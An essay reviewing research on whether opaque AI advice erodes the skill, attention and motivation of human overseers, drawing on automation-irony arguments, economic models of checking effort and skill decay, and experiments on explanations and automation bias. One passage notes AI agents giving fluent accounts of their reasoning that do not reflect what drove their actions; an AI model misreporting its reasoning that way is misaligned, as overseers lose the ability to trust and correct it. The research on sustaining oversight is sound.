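# Whether Opaque AI Advice Erodes the Skill and Motivation of Human Overseers

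## What an overseer needs and how opacity could weaken it

Human oversight of AI means a person watches an automated system, notices when it is wrong, and corrects or stops it. A radiologist does this when reading a scan that a program has already marked, and so does a programmer who reviews code that an AI system wrote before approving it. The EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning the overseer cannot tell why the system gave a particular output. For more than forty years, researchers have worried that supervising automation makes people worse at supervising it. A narrower worry is that opacity contributes to this decline, so that people who act on advice without understanding the reasons for it lose skill, stop paying attention or stop caring. The narrower claim needs its own evidence, because people might decline in the same way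 under automation they understand.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of inaccuracy. When the model flagged someone, a civil servant had to review the case by hand, but received no information about why the score was high. People who asked what mistake they had made got no answer, partly because the civil servants did not know either, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than others. A reviewer who cannot see the reasons behind a score would struggle to notice that nationality is one of them.

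These reviewers lacked information at the time of review. The Dutch case does not settle whether years of reviewing unexplained scores also made them worse at judging files.

### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most widely used list of requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They hold that an effective overseer needs causal power (the overseer can act to change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Self-control covers attention, so even an overseer with good intentions fails this condition if watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

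Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because the other conditions already cover what it involves, which is knowing what to do and being able to do it. They instead treat competence as something that makes those conditions likely to hold, and add that an overseer without it will rarely be effective. Competence is therefore the natural place to look for slow damage, because an overseer's ability can decline while their authority, screen and job description stay the same.

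The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of moral responsibility in oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) break monitoring into smaller steps. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Opacity removes cues, inattention makes overseers miss the cues they have, and lost skill makes them misread the ones they notice. When an overseer approves a bad output, any of these steps may have failed, and the approval alone does not show which.

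### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the older worry. Bainbridge wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators must also monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone who can.

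Overseers need skill to take over a process, and that skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of watching, the expert may be a novice again, and will have trouble telling whether a strange reading means a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Knowledge also depends on use, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what follows, which classroom teaching does not replace. Even a skilled overseer can lack a current picture of the process. Operators of manual plants might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in to answer an alarm lacks that preparation.

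Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice has to handle unusual cases that require more skill than average.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms help, but someone must notice when the alarm system fails. Keeping a log helps little, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Worse, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator has no independent standard to check it against and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

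She also considered motivation, arguing that a monitoring job without skill is very boring yet carries great responsibility, and that it lowers workers' status. At one automated plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

Very little of this depends on opacity, since an operator who watches a perfectly transparent controller still gets no practice at controlling. Opacity matters only when a person must check the details of a computer's decisions. Bainbridge wrote that the computer must then use methods and criteria, and work at a rate, that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement starts. But she also wondered whether a display that makes everything effortless to take in might teach the operator less about the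 plant, because people remember best what they have had to think about. A clear explanation could do harm in the same way.

The paper is an argument, not an experiment. It cites other people's studies to support individual steps, but does not measure the same operators before and after automation. Its argument has still held up well. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task without a person directing each one. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the person supervising an agent carries an extra burden, because that person is usually also its user and wants the task finished.

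### Four effects that leave different traces

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. It shows as a fall in unaided performance when the same person is tested without the aid, once before it was introduced and again some time later. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, considers deskilling the most visible kind of skill failure, because earlier assessments recorded the competence. It also considers it the simplest to treat in principle, by restoring the practice. Worry about deskilling is common even among people who build AI. Some employees of the AI developer Anthropic told the company that they feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code, but without an earlier test nobody can tell whether those skills have declined.

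Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work through which the person would have learned it. A before-and-after comparison cannot reveal it, because someone who trains with the aid from the first day has no earlier skill to lose. Detecting it requires training one group with the aid and another without it, then later testing both without it. Tsim and colleagues say there is no direct evidence so far of never-skilling in clinical trainees. They also repeat a caution from the medical literature that surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. A missing skill matters for oversight only if the overseer will one day need it to take over or to recognise a mistake.

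A person whose skill is fully intact can still monitor poorly. Complacency means checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Poor monitoring shows up as errors that the person catches when working alone but misses when using the aid. It can begin within the first hour of using a system and should end as soon as the aid is removed, whereas deskilling takes time and shows most clearly when the aid is absent.

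Overseers also need the motivation to do the work. When they disengage, their thoughts wander, their checks get shorter and they leave optional evidence unopened. Intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do a task for its own sake, usually has to be measured by asking people how competent and autonomous they feel and whether they enjoy the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had twenty minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers. Many went through every answer one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants asked for insight into how the AI decided and for a way to contribute something meaningful. The workshops had no comparison group with a more intelligible grader, so they show what overseers want but not whether getting it would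 keep them motivated.

The four effects reinforce one another. Someone who checks less gets less practice. If feeling competent motivates people, as the psychological theory that Faas and colleagues draw on holds, then losing skill should also make them less motivated to check. The effects are also easy to confuse, since a bored expert who skims a test scores like someone who has forgotten how to do the job.

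Signal detection theory removes part of the confusion. It measures how well someone tells faulty work from sound work by sensitivity,

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of faulty items the person flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items they flag, and $z$ converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an illustration in which reviewers catch 50 percent of errors while wrongly flagging 5 percent of sound items. The same reviewers would catch 78.9 percent if they were willing to flag 20 percent of sound items. In both cases $d'$ is 1.645. So a fall in the hit rate from 79 to 50 percent may involve no loss of skill at all; the reviewers may simply have become more reluctant to object. A study that reports only how many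 errors people caught cannot tell these apart.

Gan and Gan also suggest a check for deference. If the person and the automated checker contribute independent evidence, the square of their joint $d'$ should equal the sum of the squares of their separate $d'$ values. If it is lower, either their evidence overlaps or the team isn't using all the evidence the checker provides, for example because the person defers to it.

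### Kinds of opacity, and a property that is not opacity

A system can be opaque because nobody shows a reason, as in the Dutch benefit office.

Advice can also be opaque when the reasons are given but the person cannot follow them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that no human could understand even in principle from systems that are opaque only in practice, because the user lacks the training or because there are too many parts to go through. Opacity in practice depends on the user as well as the system, so the same output can be clear to an engineer and opaque to a caseworker. Mitchell and colleagues describe a problem of volume with AI agents, which generate long records of reasoning, tool use and changes of plan faster than anyone can read them.

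Finally, an agent can give a fluent account of its reasoning that does not reflect what drove its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues note. This probably affects officials differently from getting no reason, because they may feel informed and stop looking instead of noticing that something is missing. An experiment that compares "explanation" with "no explanation" could count such a false account as the transparent condition.

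Verifiability, or how easily a person can tell whether an output is correct, varies separately from opacity. Some colonoscopy systems draw a box on the screen around a suspected polyp, a small growth on the lining of the bowel. The doctor doesn't know which features of the image triggered the box, but can look inside it and judge the tissue. Wood and Rebera give a similar case, in which an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat and a human reviewer sees on the video that there is no weapon. The output of a transparent method can also be hard to check. Anyone can follow a published points formula that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, but it may take years to learn whether a given prediction was right.

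A doctor can easily check a box that the system draws around a suspected polyp, but only if the doctor can recognise a polyp, so an overseer who loses that skill also loses the ability to verify the advice. Finding a polyp that the system missed is harder, because the doctor has to search the whole image as if there were no system. Even so, if doctors who work with such boxes get worse at finding polyps unaided, a simpler explanation than hidden reasoning is that they have stopped searching.

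Opacity could harm overseers because it withholds feedback they might learn from, can make checking harder and so less frequent, and may leave them feeling that their judgment adds nothing. But it could also protect them, because a person without an explanation may have to work the case out alone and so get practice. Argument alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

### The study that would settle it

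The ideal study would first test experienced workers and trainees without an aid, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group would work unaided, another would receive AI advice without intelligible reasons, and the third would receive the same advice, with the same mistakes on the same cases, plus true reasons they could follow. Over some months of ordinary work, the researchers would record how long people spend on checks, how much wrong advice they accept, and how they feel about the job. They would then remove the aid and test everyone on new cases, both faulty and sound, paying a randomly chosen half for accuracy. If payment restored the lost performance, the decline would be due to reduced effort rather than lost skill.

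The unaided group is the most important one for studies to include, because it shows why people given opaque advice end up less skilled than people given intelligible advice. If the opaque-advice group has fallen behind the unaided group and the group given reasons has not, then opacity erodes skill. If the opaque-advice group is level with the unaided group and the group given reasons has pulled ahead, then explanations teach, and people given opaque advice only miss that benefit. If both advised groups have instead fallen equally far below the unaided group, then automation caused the decline and opacity added nothing to it.

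Reasons often make an output easier to check as well as understand, so researchers would have to run the comparison twice, once on a task where checking takes little effort and once on a task where it takes a lot. Another group could receive fluent explanations that don't give the real reasons for the output.

Such a study would need to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of $d'$ is about 0.25 for the reviewers in their illustration. A fall in detection from 50 to 40 percent at a constant false-alarm rate changes $d'$ by roughly the same amount, so a single test of that size could easily miss a real decline in one person. Researchers would need more cases, repeated tests or results pooled over many people.

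Gan and Gan propose the nearest practical design. An organisation gives a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that every team eventually gets it and the time since adoption varies by chance. It then tests each team at intervals with the tool removed. Separately randomising who gets extra training would show whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline. This design improves on before-and-after comparisons like those made in colonoscopy, which cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of patients. It would isolate the effect of opacity only if some teams also received a version of the tool whose reasons they could follow.

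## Models of skill loss and reduced effort

Formal models show which assumptions a decline in skill or effort depends on, but they cannot replace such a study. Most describe automation in general, and few include opacity.

### When a check is worth the effort

The simplest model treats the decision to check as a comparison of costs and benefits. A check is worth making when

$$p \times L \times \Delta > c,$$

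where $p$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $L$ is the loss if the error gets through, $\Delta$ is how much the check raises the chance of catching the error, and $c$ is the cost of the effort.

Suppose a caseworker reviews an AI system's decisions on benefit applications. (The numbers here are invented.) The AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, a missed error costs €200, and a check raises the chance of catching an error from 10 to 70 percent. The check is worth 0.05 × €200 × 0.6 = €6. If it takes €4 worth of the caseworker's time and effort, the caseworker should do it.

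Suppose the AI improves and is wrong in only 2 percent of cases. The same check is now worth €2.40, less than the €4 it costs, so the caseworker should skip it. Skipping it is a sound response to the lower error rate rather than complacency. The average cost per case falls from €7 (€4 for the check and €3 for the errors it misses) to €3.60.

Opacity can make checking more expensive and less effective. Suppose the AI is still wrong in 5 percent of cases but gives no usable reasons. The caseworker may need twice as long to reconstruct each case, so the check costs €8 but is worth only €6. Or the check may take as long as before but catch only 40 percent of errors, which cuts its value to €3. If both happen, checking is worth the cost only when the AI is wrong in more than 13 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for the intelligible system.

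The result also depends on who bears the loss. A caseworker who bears only a quarter of it would value the original check at €1.50 and sensibly skip it, although the employer would want it made and would call skipping it complacency.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a cost-benefit account of this kind and tested it in five studies with 731 participants. People chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones, where checking the answer without a path takes much more work. Written directions ("left, up, right") are harder to follow than a highlighted path, and people who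 got them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which fits the inequality, as do the other results.

The mazes were a favourable case for explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the error. The path showed both how the AI had reached its answer and whether the answer was right, so the studies cannot separate the effect of opacity from that of verifiability.

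*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and that for a single decision it matters much less whether the explanation describes the AI's real reasoning. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld were sorting experiments whose results were already known.

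On this account too, people still need skill when they can verify an AI's advice. They have to recognise a good answer, as the doctor must with a boxed polyp, and they need a way to proceed after rejecting a bad one. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right, and who solve the case themselves when it is wrong. If the AI is right only 10 percent of the time, someone who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 82 percent with it, and someone who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent. Neither ever accepts wrong advice, so a measure of overreliance would not detect the difference between them.

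Opacity can also lead people to check more. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) gives an example in which the decision-maker can pay for one more piece of evidence after receiving the AI's advice. When the AI is uninterpretable, the decision-maker has more reason to pay, and the final decision is more accurate. A further check can add more information when the advice is unexplained, which raises $\Delta$. The example is constructed, so it proves only that this effect is possible. Still, it means that opacity can increase or reduce checking, depending on whether it makes a check more informative or harder.

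### Effort beside a reliable AI

The inequality covers one case at a time and takes the person's authority as given. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask how a person's effort changes when an organisation decides who has the final say. In their model a person and an AI both look for the best option. The AI finds the option that the organisation prefers with probability $E$. The person finds the options' values with probability $e$, which depends on effort, and may prefer a different option from the organisation. If the person values the AI's choice at a fraction $\beta$ of their own favourite, then in a simple version of the model effort is

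$$e = 1 - \beta E \quad \text{or} \quad e = 1 - E,$$

where the left-hand formula applies when the person decides and the right-hand one when the AI does. Take an AI that succeeds 80 percent of the time and a person who values its choice half as much as their own. Effort is 0.6 if the person has the final say and only 0.2 if the AI does. Athey and colleagues describe people in this position as tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

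The person's effort falls as the AI gets better under either arrangement, and this can leave the organisation worse off. In one version of the model, the person and the organisation want the same thing and the AI has the final say. Without an AI, the person makes full effort and always finds the best option. With an AI that finds it half the time, the person also finds it only half the time, so in a quarter of cases neither does. An organisation might therefore choose a less reliable AI than the best one available, or none.

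The result depends on how strongly effort responds to the AI's quality. If people reduce their effort only slightly, a better AI is always worth having. The result also depends on a restriction that matters for oversight, which is that the AI in the basic model either finds the best option or recommends nothing. Because it never gives wrong advice, people cut back on searching for an answer, not on checking for mistakes. When Athey and colleagues let the AI sometimes recommend a worse option, a person with the final say works harder to avoid having to rely on it. Opacity is not a factor, since everyone knows how capable the AI is and nobody needs to interpret its advice.

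*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the cost of motivating people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitive as the AI becomes more reliable. If the AI were wrong once in a thousand cases, for example, a €4 check would be worthwhile for the invented caseworker only if they stood to lose more than about €6,700 from each missed error.

### Skill as a stock that decays

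A check can also have a value that the inequality leaves out, because it gives the person practice. Gan and Gan include this by treating the ability to detect errors as a stock, which the organisation must keep topping up. Their accounting is

$$K_{t+1} = qK_t + u_t,$$

where $K_t$ is human capability at time $t$, $q$ is the share that survives to the next period, and $u_t$ is what new practice and training add. Practice is costly because work that people do by hand could go faster through the automated system.

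Gan and Gan measure capability in units of $d'^2$, using the same additive rule as their check for deference:

$$d'^2 = B + K + G.$$

Here $B$ is what people could detect without special training, $K$ is what their expertise adds, and $G$ is what the automated checker adds. When the checker fails, $G$ drops to zero and only $B + K$ remains.

The organisation in the model chooses how much practice and training to pay for, weighing their cost against the harm from missed errors. It knows that skills decay and that the checker will sometimes fail. Gan and Gan simulated this choice for three checkers of different quality, holding false alarms at 5 percent. The table shows the results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption, and then when it fails.

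| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability $K$ | Errors detected with the checker | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In simulations with illustrative parameters, moving from the worst checker to the best raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works. When the checker first fails, the same change lowers detection from 75.0 to 21.5 percent.

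This happens because evidence has diminishing returns. Suppose training adds one unit for people with a capability of 0.48. According to the detection formula, they would then catch about 16 percentage points more errors without a checker, about 10 points more with the least informative checker, and about 0.2 points more with the most informative one, which leaves almost nothing to catch. The organisation pays for skill all the time but gets its full benefit only during interruptions, so it buys less skill when the checker is better.

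The people in this model use all the evidence they have, and none of them are complacent or bored. The managers foresee the loss of skill and accept it, which is the right choice on average given their aim of minimising total cost. Over a long run of working and interrupted periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, and the one with the worst misses 15.0 percent. During interruptions alone, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent, and the one with the worst misses 23.0 percent. Whether the loss of skill is a problem therefore depends on whether the organisation cares about its average performance or needs to meet a minimum at all times.

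Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and detects 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker first fails.

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the checker has failed. Gan and Gan show with a separate example why this may be too late. Suppose the task needs a capability of 1, people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1 throughout, it must start with

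$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372,$$

or 37 percent more than the task requires. The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already close to finishing, or if working without the checker restores skill quickly.

The predicted decline in skill depends mainly on the assumption that expertise and the checker substitute for each other. Gan and Gan prove that they do whenever reviewers are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3 percent of sound items. With a stricter limit, a weak checker and human skill can make each other more valuable, and the prediction may then fail. It can also fail where experts get more out of a tool because they can interpret its output, since the evidence from the two is then no longer simply additive. If training is cheap or skills last for years, the loss may be too small to matter.

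The equations don't include opacity. They represent the checker only by how much information it adds, so a fully transparent checker with the same accuracy would produce the same table. But two of Gan and Gan's assumptions are harder to defend for an opaque checker. They assume that people combine the checker's evidence correctly with their own, which is difficult if people can't tell what the evidence is based on. They also assume that people know when the checker has failed. If an opaque checker failed unnoticed, people would have no reason to start rebuilding their skills.

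### Learning from failures that become rare

In Gan and Gan's model the organisation decides how much practice people get. Singh and colleagues make practice depend partly on the AI itself, because people learn when it fails and they have to do the work. They consider workers whose output is worse than the AI's. A firm chooses $h$, the share of the work that goes through the worker. If $\pi$ is the probability that the AI fails, $\varphi$ the rate at which people learn and $\gamma$ the rate at which unused skill erodes, a worker's skill holds steady when

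$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi + \gamma}.$$

With the learning and erosion rates from one of the paper's illustrations (0.5 and 0.3), the worker must take part in 57 percent of the work when the AI fails 45 percent of the time. The share rises to 86 percent at a failure rate of 10 percent, and to 98 percent at a failure rate of 1 percent. It rises because people learn less from each hour of work with the AI when failures are rarer, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

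A firm has the opposite incentive. Involving a worker who is less accurate than the AI lowers output now, and the firm benefits from the worker's skill only when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues show that when a firm whose workers cannot leave expects failures to become rarer, it will often involve them less and never more. So the firm may give workers less practice just when they need more to maintain their skills. Competition for workers can counteract this. If pay is standardised and people choose jobs partly for the skills they will gain, firms may offer more hands-on work to attract them.

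Two assumptions limit how far this carries over to overseers. Singh and colleagues assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, which excludes the expert operator whose decline worried Bainbridge. They also assume that people learn nothing when the AI never fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) adopts the same formula and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive machine input to keep their unaided skill, but it also considers a version in which checking a correct output teaches something. Let $\kappa$ be how much a person learns from checking a correct output, as a fraction of what they learn from a failure. The share needed to keep skill steady becomes

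$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\varphi\,[\pi + \kappa(1-\pi)] + \gamma}.$$

For an AI that fails 1 percent of the time, the required share is 98 percent if $\kappa$ is zero and 54 percent if $\kappa$ is one half. If $\kappa$ is one, the share is 37.5 percent however reliable the AI is, so the irony disappears. The irony therefore depends on how much people learn from confirming correct work, and is not a general law of automation.

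$\kappa$ is also the most natural place to include opacity in a model of skill. Giving reasons with a correct answer could raise $\kappa$ by teaching the reviewer, or lower it by sparing the reviewer the work. The models do not specify the size of $\kappa$, which only experiments on learning can measure.

### What self-determination theory predicts

In all these models, people make an effort only when some reward outweighs it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the intrinsic rewards of a task, and an overseer who likes finding mistakes would check more than the inequality predicts. Self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, tries to explain when people lose that willingness. *Self-determination theory and the facilitation of intrinsic motivation, social development, and well-being* (2000) proposes that people have innate psychological needs for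 competence (feeling able to do something well), autonomy (feeling that one acts by choice), and relatedness (connection with other people).

*Self-determination theory in the workplace* (Gagné, Olafsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of motives that runs from no motive at all, to seeking rewards or avoiding punishment, to protecting one's self-esteem, to thinking the work matters, to intrinsic motivation. Pooled results from many workplace studies link satisfied psychological needs to motives nearer the intrinsic end and to better performance.

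An overseer who feels neither competent nor in charge should therefore move the other way, checking because the employer requires it, and might do only the parts that the employer can see. In the pooled results, motivation by reward and punishment had a negligible effect on performance. Believing that the work matters predicted performance better than enjoying it did. Boredom is thus a smaller danger than concluding that the checks change nothing, since an overseer could find the checks dull and still make them carefully.

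Opaque AI advice could reduce overseers' motivation by weakening their sense of competence and autonomy. People who cannot see why an AI disagreed with them get little evidence of their own competence, and people who must sign a decision they cannot assess may not feel that it is theirs. But self-determination theory predicts harm from the loss of competence and autonomy, whatever causes it. An AI that explains itself perfectly and is always better than the overseer could damage the overseer's sense of competence just as much. Overseers also keep some autonomy if they may freely overrule an opaque AI. Gagné and colleagues list the effect of AI on these needs as a question for future research, so applying the theory to opaque advice is still an extrapolation.

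Self-determination theory also conflicts with the economic models about remedies. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone. Even someone slightly more accurate than the AI will accept its answer if the advantage is too small to justify the effort, so the paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions. But in self-determination theory, a reward can weaken the interest people already had in the work. A bonus might then lead to more checks while making the overseer less willing to check without one. Gagné and colleagues note that the pooled studies of rewards mostly used simple, repetitive tasks, so it is uncertain whether skilled reviewers would react the same way.

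## Experiments on how closely people check automated advice

According to the cost-benefit model, people will check a reliable system less, and explanations will improve their checking only if the explanations make errors easier to find. Psychologists studied how people monitor automation long before AI systems could give explanations, and their early experiments suggest that people can monitor a system badly even when it isn't opaque.

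### Complacency in the laboratory

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine handled system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one.

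When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could recognise a failure when they looked for one, so the other tasks probably drew their attention away. A low error rate can't fully explain the missed failures either, because the constant-reliability condition included people whose routine was unreliable throughout.

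Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, which is too short for anyone to lose a skill. They measure how well people check the advice, but they cannot show whether years of checking less would make someone worse at the task.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students who monitored a simulated flight using only the instruments responded to 97 percent of the events that mattered. Students who also had an automated aid responded to only 59 percent of those events when the aid failed to flag them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, many of them without checking the instruments, which took little more than a glance and would have shown the error.

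Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Experts also show automation bias, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Telling reviewers to be more careful after they miss an error is therefore unlikely to help much.

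In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs each. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, and others from one that was right about 75 percent. The recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, were more likely to accept its recommendations, and assessed the applicants less accurately. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

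Athey and colleagues' basic model predicts the same pattern, although its AI never gives wrong advice and Dell'Acqua's sometimes did. The two groups in Dell'Acqua's experiment had AIs of different quality but could understand them equally well, so opacity cannot explain the gap between the groups.

### Whether reasons help people catch errors

Several early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. This was weak evidence for the hope of explainable AI's designers that people who could see a system's reasons would notice when the reasoning was bad, because the AI in those studies was much better at the task than its users. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 percent of the time, the AI 87.0 percent, and the two together 74.6 percent, so the users would have been right more often if they had always agreed with the AI.

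In that situation, anything that makes people agree more will raise their accuracy. For a yes-or-no decision, the change in accuracy that an explanation brings is

$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, and $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ are the increases in how often people accept right and wrong advice. Suppose explanations make people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any advice at all. With an AI that is right 87 percent of the time, accuracy rises by 3.7 points, although nobody has become better at spotting mistakes. With an AI that is right half the time, accuracy does not change.

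Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In studies with 1,626 participants, people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. In the reviews, this highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, while the logic questions came with a short written justification.

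People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not improve their combined accuracy. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study with 150 people, accuracy fell less on the AI's wrong answers when the display also highlighted words that supported the opposite verdict. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these extra highlights kept people from stopping at the first highlighted sentence. But overall accuracy was lower when both sides were highlighted than when only one was.

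*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested natural-language explanations of advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. The odds of a correct decision were about 16 percent higher with explanations, a barely statistically significant result. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, a difference small enough to be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

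The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the main exception among these early experiments, because a highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives Vasconcelos's account of why other studies found no benefit. In one earlier experiment, an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the summary by working through the explanation was about as hard as checking it by reading the passage, and many people did neither and accepted the AI's answer.

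### Clinicians given wrong advice

The results are not much better in medical experiments, where participants have years of training. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

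The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance.

An accurate explanation helps an overseer catch bad advice only if the overseer knows enough to recognise the fault it reveals. In this study, the explanations highlighted areas that had little to do with the illness, so a clinician could have seen the fault and rejected the advice. But about two thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have understood what a strange highlight meant.

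In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Before rating each mammogram, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from an AI.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
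| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases. If reviewers lost some of their expertise over the years, the loss would show only in cases where the AI was wrong.

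The researchers in both studies chose which AI mistakes the clinicians would see. Medical AI has improved since 2023, which changes how often clinicians see a wrong suggestion, but not necessarily how they respond to it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a newer study in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged skin images. In that study too, adding explanations to the AI's recommendations may have done more harm than good in some situations.

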